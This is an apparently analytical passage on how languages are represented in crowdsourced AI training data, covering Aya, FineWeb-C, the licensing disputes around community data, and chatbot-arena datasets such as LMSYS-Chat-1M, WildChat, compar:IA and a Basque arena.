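Malagasy, the national language of Madagascar, had the most items, with 14,597 (7.2% of the dataset), and Kurdish had the fewest, with 79. English made up 2.05% of the dataset, compared with more than 40% of OpenAssistant. By the usual grouping, 31 of the 65 languages are low-resource, 12 are mid-resource and 22 are high-resource.

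The largest share is enough to set a lower limit on the effective number of languages. No language's share $s_i$ exceeds 0.0715, so each squared share is at most 0.0715 times the share itself. The shares add up to 1, which gives

$$\sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; 0.0715\sum_i s_i = 0.0715 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{0.0715} \approx 14$$

The figure would be close to its lower limit of 14 only if about 14 languages made up nearly all the data in equal parts. It would reach its upper limit of about 53 if every language except Malagasy, English and Kurdish had the same number of items. Even the lower limit is almost four times OpenAssistant's 3.6.

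A language needed at least 50 items to enter the release, and at least 37 of the 101 planned languages were left out. Catalan and Czech are missing, although both are high-resource languages and Catalan speakers had written more than 2,000 messages for OpenAssistant. The organisers added Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, to the original list because its speakers contributed so much.

Contributions also differed widely by region, and more regional leads didn't always mean more contributions. Asian languages account for 58.8% of all contributions and African languages for 27.4%, which leaves 13.8% for Europe, Latin America and other regions. Europe and Latin America had four of the six regional leads and 46 of the planned languages, yet Africa contributed about twice as much with one lead and 14 languages.

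It is harder to tell how much the ambassadors mattered, because Singh and colleagues do not compare languages that had an ambassador with languages that had none. They thank about 60 ambassadors by name in the conference version of the paper but do not give their languages, so outsiders cannot easily make the comparison either. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a language with many enthusiastic speakers is more likely to have an ambassador.

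The number of items in each language also partly reflects how well its volunteers worked together, because the dataset includes edits as well as new items.

| Origin of the item | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New item | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| Edit of an Aya item | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| Edit of an item made from a template | 11,013 | 5.4% |
| Edit of a machine translation | 7,757 | 3.8% |
| Edit of an item from xP3, an older dataset | 2,859 | 1.4% |

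The release contains every new item, plus every edited version that differs from its source by at least five characters. If one volunteer wrote a request and answer and another improved them, the dataset has both versions. A language whose volunteers often edited one another's work therefore has more items than a language with as many original requests but no editors. Without the edits of Aya items, the total would be 160,473. Singh and colleagues do not break this total down by language, so each language's share of original requests could differ somewhat from its published share of the dataset.

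The table also shows that volunteers made little use of the machine translations. The organisers had put about a million translated items on the site for people to correct, but fewer than 8,000 corrected ones reached the dataset.

### What is known about the Malagasy volunteers

Very little is on record about how Malagasy came first. Singh and colleagues mention its ambassador once, in a sentence about plans for 2024. The ambassador wanted to hold hackathons, short collaborative programming events, to build voice-to-text apps with the Aya data for Malagasy speakers who cannot read. There seems to be no published account of how the ambassador found contributors, what events the group held or how many people took part.

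According to the published statistics, contributors shared the work most evenly in Malagasy, Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese. The Malagasy total therefore cannot be the work of one prolific writer.

The average Malagasy contributor produced a lot. English and Portuguese appear to be the only languages with more than 80 annotators. If so, Malagasy had at most 80, who produced at least 180 items each on average, compared with about 127 across all languages and about 32 for English. The amount each person contributed seems to have mattered more to the Malagasy total than the number of people who joined.

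A group that met regularly and worked towards weekly targets would produce this pattern, and a burst of publicity probably would not. But a few dozen unusually committed people could have done the same work with hardly any organising, and the statistics fit both explanations.

The number of Malagasy speakers does not explain the language's share of Aya. Global Voices' *In Madagascar, a writing workshop promoting Malagasy online* puts that number at around 30 million, or about 0.4% of the world's population, which gives Malagasy a representation ratio of about 19 in Aya. The article describes a workshop in May 2025 at which 24 people practised writing in Malagasy for Wikipedia and similar sites. One student had always wanted to write in the language but had not known where to start. The workshop took place well after Aya's collection ended, and the article doesn't mention Aya, so it can't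 explain the 2023 result. It suggests, however, that some Malagasy speakers will write without pay if someone gives them an opportunity.

### Languages with only one writer

Most languages had far fewer annotators than the totals suggest, with a median of 15 per language. Twelve languages had at most five contributors each, including Zulu and Sindhi, which had one each.

Singh and colleagues found no direct link between a language's number of annotators and its number of items. English, with 130 annotators, has only about a third more items than the average language, which has about 3,100. Some individuals contributed more than all the volunteers for some languages did, including one person who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic. Many others contributed only one or two items, and the average annotator was active on five days. Whole groups could also stop contributing,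 as the Burmese volunteers did when civil war broke out.

Small numbers are a particular problem for quality control, because Aya's contributors checked one another's work. After someone wrote an item, another speaker of the language could approve it or edit it, and other speakers could then rate the edit. In a language with one annotator, nobody else is there to notice a spelling mistake, a false statement or a misunderstanding of the task. The quality score fails too. If nobody has voted on a person's new items, $T$ is zero and the fraction $T_+/T$ has no value. (In one passage, Singh and colleagues name only Sindhi as having a single active annotator, so someone else may have rated Zulu items without writing any.)

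Two or three annotators are better than one, but they repeatedly review each other's work, so a mistake they share can survive every check. A larger group may not correct a mistake early either. The person with 3,684 contributions had misunderstood the format, using a passage of text as the request and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction to continue it. Singh and colleagues noticed this case, but they expect that some items without a proper instruction remain in the dataset.

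When a language has only one annotator, that person's interests, opinions, dialect and manners become the data for the whole language, even if they make no mistakes. Singh and colleagues give the example of French, where the items may cover French history, food and songs but leave out Québec, Togo and Senegal if most of the active contributors come from France. Style also depends on the annotator. The Yoruba pronoun for "they" can refer respectfully to one person, and the organisers let each annotator decide how formal to be. Fifteen annotators will vary in that choice, but with only one, readers cannot tell from the data whether a style is common among speakers of the language or particular to that person.

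The freedom to choose topics can also make the data richer by bringing in contributions that a company ordering Telugu data from a contractor might never have thought to request. Telugu schoolchildren learn a traditional form of poetry called Sathakam, which existing chatbots handled badly. The Telugu ambassador told a Toronto newspaper that the group had included as many of these poems as it could find. More than one contributor wrote items with their grandparents.

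The 50-item threshold counts items, not contributors, so one person can meet it alone in a few days. If the organisers had required at least six contributors per language, they would have excluded 12 of the dataset's 65 languages. Those 12 would then have had no human-written data in Aya, which may well be worse for their speakers than data from a few people.

### Other volunteer drives organised by language

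Hugging Face's FineWeb-C project also relied on volunteer leads for individual languages, but its volunteers had an easier task. They read samples of web text and rated how educational they were. Developers can use the ratings to train filters that select pretraining text, so FineWeb-C is not alignment data. The organisers gave the leads a *Communications Pack* of ready-made posts and images to adapt for their own communities.

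Figures on the project's growth come from three sources: the call for volunteers, Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C* (2024), published about two weeks after the start; an April snapshot of Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C Leaderboard*; and the closing report, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025).

| Date | Ratings | Languages | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | 34,571 | 95 | 321 |
| April 2025 | 58,125 | 122 | 452 |
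| 8 July 2025 | 58,185 | 122 | 465 |

About 59% of the ratings arrived in roughly the first two weeks, and only 60 ratings arrived between April and July. The early enthusiasm reached many more languages than OpenAssistant's publicity did, but it faded just as quickly.

FineWeb-C has almost twice as many languages as Aya, mainly because it accepted much smaller amounts of data. At first a language needed 1,000 ratings to enter the dataset, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *fineweb c* (2025), an entry in the Danish government's data catalogue. Twelve languages had reached that number by late December 2024. The final dataset has 58,185 ratings across 122 languages, an average of 477 each, so the organisers must have dropped the rule. The number of languages that a project reports is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much data each language needed to be included.

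FineWeb-C also depended on a few people. Its most active contributor made 4,614 ratings, more than the 3,015 that all contributors together made for Tatar, the language with the most ratings on Hugging Face's list. The 14 people who made at least 1,000 ratings each contributed at least a third of the total, while 368 of the 465 contributors made fewer than 100 each. There were fewer than four contributors per language on average, so many languages probably had one or two.

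Afri-Aya (2025), a smaller project that grew out of the Aya community, is a collection of images and text in 13 African languages for testing models that work with pictures. Its leaders, Kato Steven Mubiru and Bakunga Bronson, work in Kampala, Uganda, and recruited annotators across the continent. Slator's *Cohere Labs Launches Vision-Language Dataset for African Languages* quotes Mubiru describing the project as a response to a bottleneck in traditional crowdsourcing, and reports plans for 25 languages.

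People can become organisers very informally. In *From Reviewing Words to Building Africa's AI*, Mubiru recalls first getting involved when Cohere's research lab emailed to ask for help checking a list of Luganda words. Mubiru and Bronson later became the lab community's leads for Africa. Mubiru thinks most members stay because of the mentoring. Mentoring takes up organisers' time, and Mubiru writes that the community has outgrown what two people can manage, so the two are now training successors.

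Other projects also have trouble finding reviewers. Common Crawl, which runs a public web archive, has been asking volunteers since October 2024 for the addresses of web pages in languages other than English. By September 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions, from which it took more than 4,700 addresses. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) appeals for native speakers of certain languages to check what other volunteers sent in.

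## Why speakers of some languages contribute little or nothing

Aya's organisers recruited for each language separately. Singh and colleagues report that the people who registered spoke 134 languages between them, but only 65 languages reached the 50 items needed for release, so dozens of languages had at least one registered speaker and almost no data. Speakers may lack the means to take part, or a war may interrupt them. Others can't afford unpaid work, and some don't want to hand over their language on the terms offered.

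### Getting online and writing the language

Roy and Roy cite survey figures showing that 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns. Only 9.2% of the country's households own a computer. Household figures for internet access overstate how many people can readily get online, because a family with one shared phone counts as connected even if most of its members rarely get to use it.

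These obstacles cannot fully explain why OpenAssistant's first release has only 82 messages in Bengali. Nearly half of Bangladeshis, tens of millions of people, were online by the end of 2024. Catalan has around ten million speakers but more than 27 times as many messages as Bengali.

Devices and connections can also limit how much people contribute. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of Aya's users reached the site through a mobile browser. A desktop-only site would have shut out many of them, and typing a long answer on a phone is slow. Aya taught newcomers the task in video meetings. Power cuts and unstable connections cut some volunteers' meetings short, and a volunteer who dropped out of a call could miss the training.

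Software can make it harder to write in some languages, even on a good laptop. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, describe a video maker whose autocorrect keeps turning Setswana words into English. She learnt Setswana at home but is unsure how to spell some words, so her aunt's church group sends her voice notes. She is a composite character based on conversations with African data scientists and linguists between 2019 and 2024, so her story illustrates these difficulties but doesn't show how common they are.

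Instructions in English are another likely barrier, though there seem to be no published figures on how many volunteers they deter. Aya's guide advised ambassadors to write tutorials in their own languages, which suggests that the general instructions did not suit everyone. Roy and Roy cite an experiment with 294 university students, who learned less when the same material was in a foreign language.

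A website that collects text cannot gather contributions in a language with no written form. Only about half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have one, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Aya's setup could not serve the rest. Speech collection can reach some of these speakers. AI4Bharat, a research lab at an Indian university, recorded 16,237 people in 22 languages and gathered part of the data over ordinary telephone lines so that people without smartphones could take part. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric AI*, add that the lab tested its conversation topics in a rural district and rewrote those that did not fit. For example, it changed "hailing a cab" to arranging transport for cattle or grain.

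### War and other interruptions

Aya's Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers, but contributions stopped suddenly when civil war spread in Myanmar and the volunteers withdrew. The project's Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of a conflict.

Burmese is in the released dataset, but Armenian is not. The Burmese volunteers shared the work more evenly than those of most other languages, probably because so many people had contributed before the group stopped. An ambassador's departure does more damage if it comes before a group has formed to carry on the work, but Singh and colleagues don't say how many Armenian volunteers there were, so Armenian might have fallen short anyway.

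War did not always stop people from contributing. No carrier would deliver the organisers' thank-you gifts to Somalia or Yemen, yet the dataset includes Somali, and the work in that language was among the most evenly shared between contributors. Some Somali speakers live abroad, however, and the published statistics don't show how many of the contributors were in Somalia.

An interruption of this kind is unrelated to how many speakers a language has or how much they care about it. More publicity would not have helped the Burmese group, but a later deadline might have, because when a project closes on a fixed date, its dataset permanently lacks the contributions that a crisis prevented.

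### Who can afford to volunteer

Radiya-Dixit and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, argue that creating data is labour and should be paid fairly. They object that crowdsourcing often relies on unpaid or badly paid people and overlooks minority voices, and that organisers tend to consult communities without forming lasting partnerships. AI4Bharat paid its speakers according to the daily wage in their district.

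Unpaid work favours people with time to spare. More than two-thirds of those who registered for Aya were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. These figures fit that explanation, but young men are also common in online technology communities that are unpaid and take little time, so spare time may not be the reason for the skew.

Singh and colleagues say that contributors were motivated by community, identity and social justice rather than money, and that ambassadors wanted their languages to have a place in the digital economy. Volunteers also swapped recipes and playlists and argued about how to represent their languages. This account is believable, but it comes from the organisers, who give no survey figures on motives. It also leaves out people who wanted to contribute but did not have the time.

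The same project did pay Cohere's annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct machine-translated test prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, all high-resource languages. Assuming, as a guess, that each new Aya item took ten minutes to write, the volunteers' 138,844 new items would have cost about 690,000 Canadian dollars at that rate.

Whether the volunteers benefited is a separate question from why they gave their time. Cohere published the data and models for anyone to use, and Peppin and colleagues write that it made models small enough to run on a single graphics processor and offered access through WhatsApp. The first Aya model covered 101 languages. Its successors, Aya Expanse and Aya Vision, cover only 23, so they leave out at least 42 of the 65 languages in which volunteers had written data. The dataset's licence allows any company in any country to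 use the data in all 65.

### Communities that decline open release

Some communities have the people and the recordings to contribute but refuse to give their data away. According to RNZ, Te Hiku Media is a charitable media organisation that belongs collectively to five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. It builds speech technology from an archive of around 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that everyone in the archive gave full consent and that contributors keep ownership of their data.

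Te Hiku wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Its drafters warned that by simply open-sourcing their data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world" (quoted in Tarkowski, 2026, *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*). Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona described the licence as a way to build Māori capability and return benefits to the community that supplied the data. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona also rejected the label "low-resource" as insulting to a community with living native speakers, and preferred "under-resourced".

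Te Hiku's recordings are speech, not chat examples, but a project that asked Māori speakers to write conversations for open release would face the same objection.

Okorie and Omino make a related argument about African languages. In one of their composite stories, researchers build a dataset for 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, which waives all rights. A global technology company turns the data into a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and start-ups can pay. The company follows the rules, and it builds a product first because it has the computers and staff to do so.

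The two lawyers support their argument with a South African Constitutional Court ruling on copyright. The court held that a requirement to get permission burdens people who cannot read print much more than others, so the law must account for this difference. Okorie and Omino argue that open licences likewise create inequity by "treating differently situated persons as if they were the same". Omino told Tarkowski that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

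Their alternative is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL. Anyone may use the data, but users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owners choose, such as money, computing time or a role in the resulting project. The table compares it with other licences.

| Licence | Example | Who may use the material | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Common Voice | Anyone | None |
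| Apache 2.0 | Aya | Anyone, including companies | Keep the licence and copyright notices |
| Kaitiakitanga | Te Hiku's apps and speech tools | People who accept terms based on Māori protocols | For the speech tools, no surveillance, tracking or building of Māori corpora |
| NOODL | A Dholuo speech dataset from Kenya | Anyone | Credit the source and share adaptations under the same licence; users in high-income countries also provide a benefit |
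| Esethu | Developed by the African research lab Lelapa AI | Separate terms for Africa and all other countries | Modelled on NOODL, with a narrower favoured group |

The entry for Te Hiku's speech tools follows Kukutai (2024), and the Esethu entry follows Tarkowski.

Okorie and Omino write that NOODL lets users in developing countries sell products made from the data only outside Africa and the developing world, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. Whether a Nairobi start-up could sell a Dholuo app made from the data in Kenya depends on which reading is correct. NOODL also treats every country below the World Bank's high-income level as developing, so Chinese AI companies owe no benefit for using the data. It is also unclear what a community could do if a company ignored the terms, since somebody would have to notice the use and pursue it.

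Few datasets use the NOODL licence so far. In April 2026 Tarkowski knew of only the Dholuo dataset, whose contributors had chosen the licence in workshops. Mozilla Data Collective, a site for sharing datasets, also lists a NOODL-licensed dataset of 2,154 lines of Mada text with French translations.

### How communities organise and share data themselves

Radiya-Dixit and Bogen studied eight groups that work on Arabic or on Indian, African, Indonesian and Indigenous American languages. Some are based at a university or organized around a conference workshop. Others are loose networks that people join through a mailing list, Slack, Discord or WhatsApp.

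Masakhane, a network for African languages, does not assign fixed roles. Someone who joins as a translator can learn to build models, and members vote on meeting agendas. People can become authors of its papers by supplying data or relevant experience, as well as by running experiments. The Indonesian group IndoNLP used a points system to decide who became an author of NusaCrowd, its collection of Indonesian datasets, and gave more points for data in local languages. IndoNLP did not copy the datasets, so their owners kept control of them.

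These arrangements give contributors a say in what they build, which few crowdsourcing sites offer. Most of the groups still publish their data openly, and several Masakhane projects used a licence that requires only attribution. African researchers therefore disagree about licensing even when they agree that speakers should lead the work.

Mozilla Data Collective lets dataset owners decide case by case whether to open their data to everyone or only to certain kinds of user, and whether to ask for payment, recognition or something else in exchange. Users must prove their identity and sign a contract. The site hosts more than 470 datasets.

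However, control over a dataset can reduce its language's share of a training mixture, because a developer who combines dozens of datasets may skip one that requires a negotiation. Aya's organisers, for example, looked only for datasets with permissive licences when they assembled their larger collection from existing sources. Supporters of NOODL see the negotiation as a benefit because it forces the developer to deal with the people who made the data.

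### Exclusion or choice

A low language share is not enough to identify which of these causes produced it. Māori was among the languages planned for Aya but is missing from the human-written dataset. Māori speakers may have stayed away on principle, given Te Hiku's objections, or there may have been nobody to recruit them, since the organisers had not assigned Māori to any of their four regions. Samoan was also left without a region and is also missing, which makes the second explanation more likely, though two languages are not much evidence.

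Speakers contribute little for different reasons, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Better mobile tools would help a Bengali speaker who wants to contribute, and wages would help one who cannot work for free. Neither would resolve a community's objection to a dataset's licence, and a developer who adds data in that community's language anyway overrides its decision not to contribute. Aya's larger collection includes machine-translated Māori, which raises the language's item count with text that no Māori speaker wrote.

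It is also unclear who can refuse on behalf of a language. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, and other Māori speakers may be happy to write for an open dataset. Crowdsourcing projects usually ask each volunteer for permission and treat that as enough. Shedlock, a Māori interviewee in The Spinoff's article, rejects treating data as individual property and says that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective. The two positions conflict whenever a speaker contributes something that others regard as shared. A project could reduce the conflict by consulting community organisations before it opens a language for contributions, but it would still have to decide whom to consult.

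### Varieties hidden behind one label

A language can be well represented while some of its speakers contribute nothing. Malay is one of the larger Southeast Asian languages in Aya, but the dataset has no contributions in regional dialects that are common in parts of Malaysia. The French items may likewise centre on France and leave out other French-speaking places.

Aya let volunteers record their dialect, but only 6.6% of registered users did, or about 200 people across all languages. That is too few to measure the balance of dialects within most languages. Many of the users who named no dialect may speak a standard variety or not think of their speech as a dialect.

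The project also kept languages separate, although many bilingual people switch between two in a single conversation. Some smaller datasets include this switching. One on Mozilla Data Collective contains the Priangan dialect of Sundanese, from West Java, mixed with Indonesian as its speakers use it. Another covers only the Banyumasan dialect of Javanese.

AI4Bharat set out to recruit enough people of different ages, genders, professions and levels of education so that the largest groups would not dominate. It also wrote some conversation topics for individual districts. This takes much more money and local knowledge than opening a website to everyone.

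Aya's contributors sometimes challenged the organisers over whether a variety was a dialect or a separate language. This mattered because a variety with its own label needed 50 items to enter the release, while one that shared a label could enter with a single item but could also be absent without anyone noticing.

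## Preference data from public chat sites, arenas and paid panels

People who wrote for OpenAssistant or Aya volunteered to build a dataset. Visitors to a free chatbot come for the answers, and the site's operator collects their requests and opinions. Taking part is easier because visitors don't have to learn a task or write example answers. However, these sites usually have no organiser for each language, so the mix of languages in the data depends on who visits.

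### How an arena turns visits into data

An arena is a public site where people compare chatbots without knowing which is which. A visitor types a request, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model or a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Each vote for a winner adds a preferred and a rejected answer to a preference dataset, much as the rankings by OpenAssistant's volunteers did.

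Arenas also use the votes to rank the models, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and predicts the probability that a voter prefers model $i$ to model $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

If model A beats model B in 75 of 100 votes, the odds are three to one, and the best-fitting strengths differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The formula can also compare models that were never paired. If B beats model C by the same margin, the odds of A beating C are nine to one, a 90% chance. Many arenas rescale the strengths so that 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, which puts A 191 points ahead of B. Training a reward model fits the same formula, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model, so the same function $\sigma$ appears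 in the reward model's penalty.

The formula does not account for language. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes in English but only 20% of those in Arabic. If 0.2% of the votes are in Arabic, A wins 59.9% overall. If that share rises to 5.2%, Arabic's estimated share of internet users, A still wins 57.9%. A proportional mix of voters would therefore not show Arabic speakers which model suits them, and they would need a separate ranking. A reward model can make more use of the extra Arabic votes because it is trained on the text of each conversation and can learn what people prefer in Arabic answers.

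### The audit of LMSYS-Chat-1M

The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and other universities launched in 2023. The million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* come from its website and date from April to August of that year. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) compared the languages of 600 sampled conversations with estimates for internet users.

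| Language | Conversations | Share of sample | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 458 | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 11 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| German | 8 | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| French | 7 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Other | 103 | 17.2% | 26.1% |

Measured against internet users, English has a representation ratio of 2.9 and Chinese one of 0.09.

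Zahra and colleagues call the sample stratified but don't say which groups they drew it from. If they stratified by language, the sample's language shares would reflect the auditors' choices rather than the visitors'. The full dataset removes most of this doubt. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 conversations tagged as English, or 77.7%, and the sample's English share is within the expected random error of that figure. The estimates for Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian are less precise because each has only one conversation in the sample of 600. The true share for each could be as high as about 0.9%, or 9,000 conversations in the full dataset, still far below any of the three languages' estimated share of internet users. The table also groups Portuguese and Russian under "other", although they are the second and third most common languages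 in the full dataset.

The baseline is less reliable than the sample. Zahra and colleagues attribute it to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but the only source of internet statistics in their references is the website Internet World Stats. They acknowledge that such estimates are open to dispute. The estimates also add up to 100%, so they apparently count each person under one language. Some of the gap may therefore come from bilingual people who choose to write in English. If the baseline were instead English's 42.1% share of the pages in Common Crawl, the ratio for English would be 1.8 rather than 2.9, but English would still be heavily overrepresented.

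Zahra and colleagues conclude that the arena ranks models by the preferences of English-speaking early adopters. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no votes, so it is only indirect evidence for this. It mixes comparisons with ordinary chats, and nearly half of its conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model. The arena's researchers also released a set of 33,000 conversations with votes, from 13,383 users, which would be a better test of whose preferences counted. Both sets date from 2023, so they don't show who votes today.

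### WildChat and the effect of free access

English is less dominant in WildChat. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots online, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Anyone who agreed to share their conversations could use them free and without an account. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, the researchers collected over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The table gives their figures for each language's share of turns in both datasets (a turn is one request and its answer).

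| Language | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0% | 52.9% |
| Chinese | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Russian | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| French | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| German | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Other | 11.3% | 14.7% |

The effective number of languages is about 3.2 for WildChat and 1.6 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat comes close to OpenAssistant's 3.6, even though no one recruited speakers of particular languages for it.

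Free access alone cannot explain the difference, because the LMSYS site was also free and required no registration. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat may have drawn users from countries where ChatGPT is banned, but does not test the idea. This explanation fits the users' locations. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong at the time, and together they account for 30% of the addresses, compared with 22% for the United States.

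The Chinese share is more than five times as high in WildChat as in the LMSYS data, and the Russian share more than four times as high. Blocked access seems more likely than model quality to be the main reason. Visitors to the LMSYS site mostly talked to small open models, which probably wrote worse Chinese and Russian than OpenAI's models did. But if quality were the main reason, the Spanish and German shares should also be higher in WildChat, and they are about the same in both datasets. Blocked access does not explain why the French share doubled.

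These shares measure traffic, and a few sources can produce a lot of it. *WildChat-4.8M*, a later and larger release, has 3.2 million conversations after the removal of toxic ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 3,099 addresses that were unusually busy or looked like shared networks, which removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed duplicates from the conversations new to this release and found that 48% of the rest were in English. A filter for repeated phrases then discarded three-quarters of the English ones. A few people or scripts sending the same request many times could shift a small language's share considerably.

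### A national arena for French

France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital affairs directorate opened their own arena, compar:IA, to the public in October 2024 to collect more data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena had received more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with 89% of the data in French.

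The published language table for compar:IA lists 357,842 items in French, 34,335 in English and 2,571 in Spanish. Its ten languages add up to 399,223 items, and the percentages imply a total of about 401,000, so the 89% share for French does not describe all 600,000 requests. The table may count conversations, since Mozilla Data Collective lists a January 2026 release with nearly 400,000 of them. compar:IA has more than 20 times as many French conversations as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has only about 15,000.

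The vote total appears to include reactions to single messages as well as votes on whole conversations. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found about 208,000 reactions of all kinds in the July 2026 research release. They had 137,293 votes left after removing ties, other languages and repeat votes on the same conversation.

Visitors to compar:IA tick a consent box and start typing. They have no accounts and receive no pay, badges or personal rankings, though the home page has shown a shared counter with a goal of 300,000 votes. Much of the site's reach comes from education. Schools and universities use it widely, and more than 1,400 people have registered for materials to run a workshop where participants discuss the models' answers. PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues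 expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026.

Termignon and colleagues argue that the data records spontaneous use because users receive no rewards, but this is doubtful for students who open the site for a lesson. Science and education together account for 32% of the topic labels, and the site has more items in Latin than in Portuguese. The Latin items may be homework or language-detection errors. Still, a course is better for the language mix than a popular video, because it brings in new people every year.

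Because the site doesn't require accounts, nobody can tell how many of the French speakers live in Québec or Senegal, how old they are or whether one person voted many times. Termignon and colleagues add that people avoid confidential work questions because the site may publish what they type, and that publicity about the site may encourage more questions about French culture than people normally ask. Licensing terms also prohibit developers from training models on answers from proprietary models and some open ones, so part of the preference data is available only for analysis and evaluation.

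The organisers began adapting the site to other languages in November 2025. Denmark's digitisation agency supports a Danish version, according to DataEthics.eu, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open public software, also lists Swedish and Lithuanian versions. The target for each new language is tens of thousands of requests and votes. By February 2026, compar:IA had 1,240 items in Danish, far below that target but more than its 1,067 in German, which has more than 20 times as many speakers.

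### Fourteen days of voting in Basque

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), a university team in the Basque Country, opened an arena to all Basque speakers for 14 days to judge the Basque models the team had trained. About 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons.

Participants first reported their education and their level of Basque. Most had a university degree and spoke the language very well or natively. For each pair of answers, they judged the content and the quality of the Basque separately, because some models give sensible answers in poor Basque. If they preferred a different model on each criterion, they also chose which answer was better overall.

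The team offered prizes for activity, which raised participation but also attracted dishonest users who voted as often as possible to win. The team looked for them with automatic rules and by hand, and banned those it found, but does not say how many there were. People have less reason to cheat on Compar:IA, but it has no accounts to ban.

The table compares the two efforts. It assumes that Basque has about 800,000 speakers, and takes 89% of compar:IA's votes to be in French.

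| | compar:IA | Basque arena |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 16 months | 14 days |
| People | 300,000 visitors | 1,680 participants |
| Votes | 250,000 | 12,890 |
| Votes per person | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Votes per million speakers | 700 worldwide, or 3,300 counting only France's population | 16,000 |

Basque has about five times as many votes per speaker as French, even counting only people in France. The votes per person are not quite comparable, because the French figure includes visitors who never voted. Still, the Basque result depended on getting a small group to vote repeatedly, which prizes and a short deadline encourage. Two weeks of data are too little to show whether this will last, and it may not, since a language with so few speakers can't easily replace voters who lose interest.

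### What wins a vote

People may vote for an answer they like over a more accurate one. In the Basque arena, voters ranked GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude scored higher on every Basque benchmark the team gave both models. Across all the models in the arena, however, the ranking agreed closely with the average benchmark scores.

Zilinskas and colleagues studied the French votes in more detail. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

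$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ A's answer has than B's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature goes with winning. With all the features included, a difference of one standard deviation went with these changes in the odds of winning:

| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
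|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Longer answer | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect is small, but together they can change the ranking of models of similar strength. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Most votes (89%) came after a single request, and bold text was more strongly associated with winning in those votes (+15.8%) than in votes after a longer conversation (+3.1%).

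These are associations, and Zilinskas and colleagues give two explanations that the data cannot separate. Formatting may sway voters, or better models may organise their answers more clearly. If formatting were mostly a distraction, correcting for it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. Instead, the corrected ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven external benchmarks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. In either case, a reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour bold text. It is not known whether Danish or Basque voters also favour such formatting.

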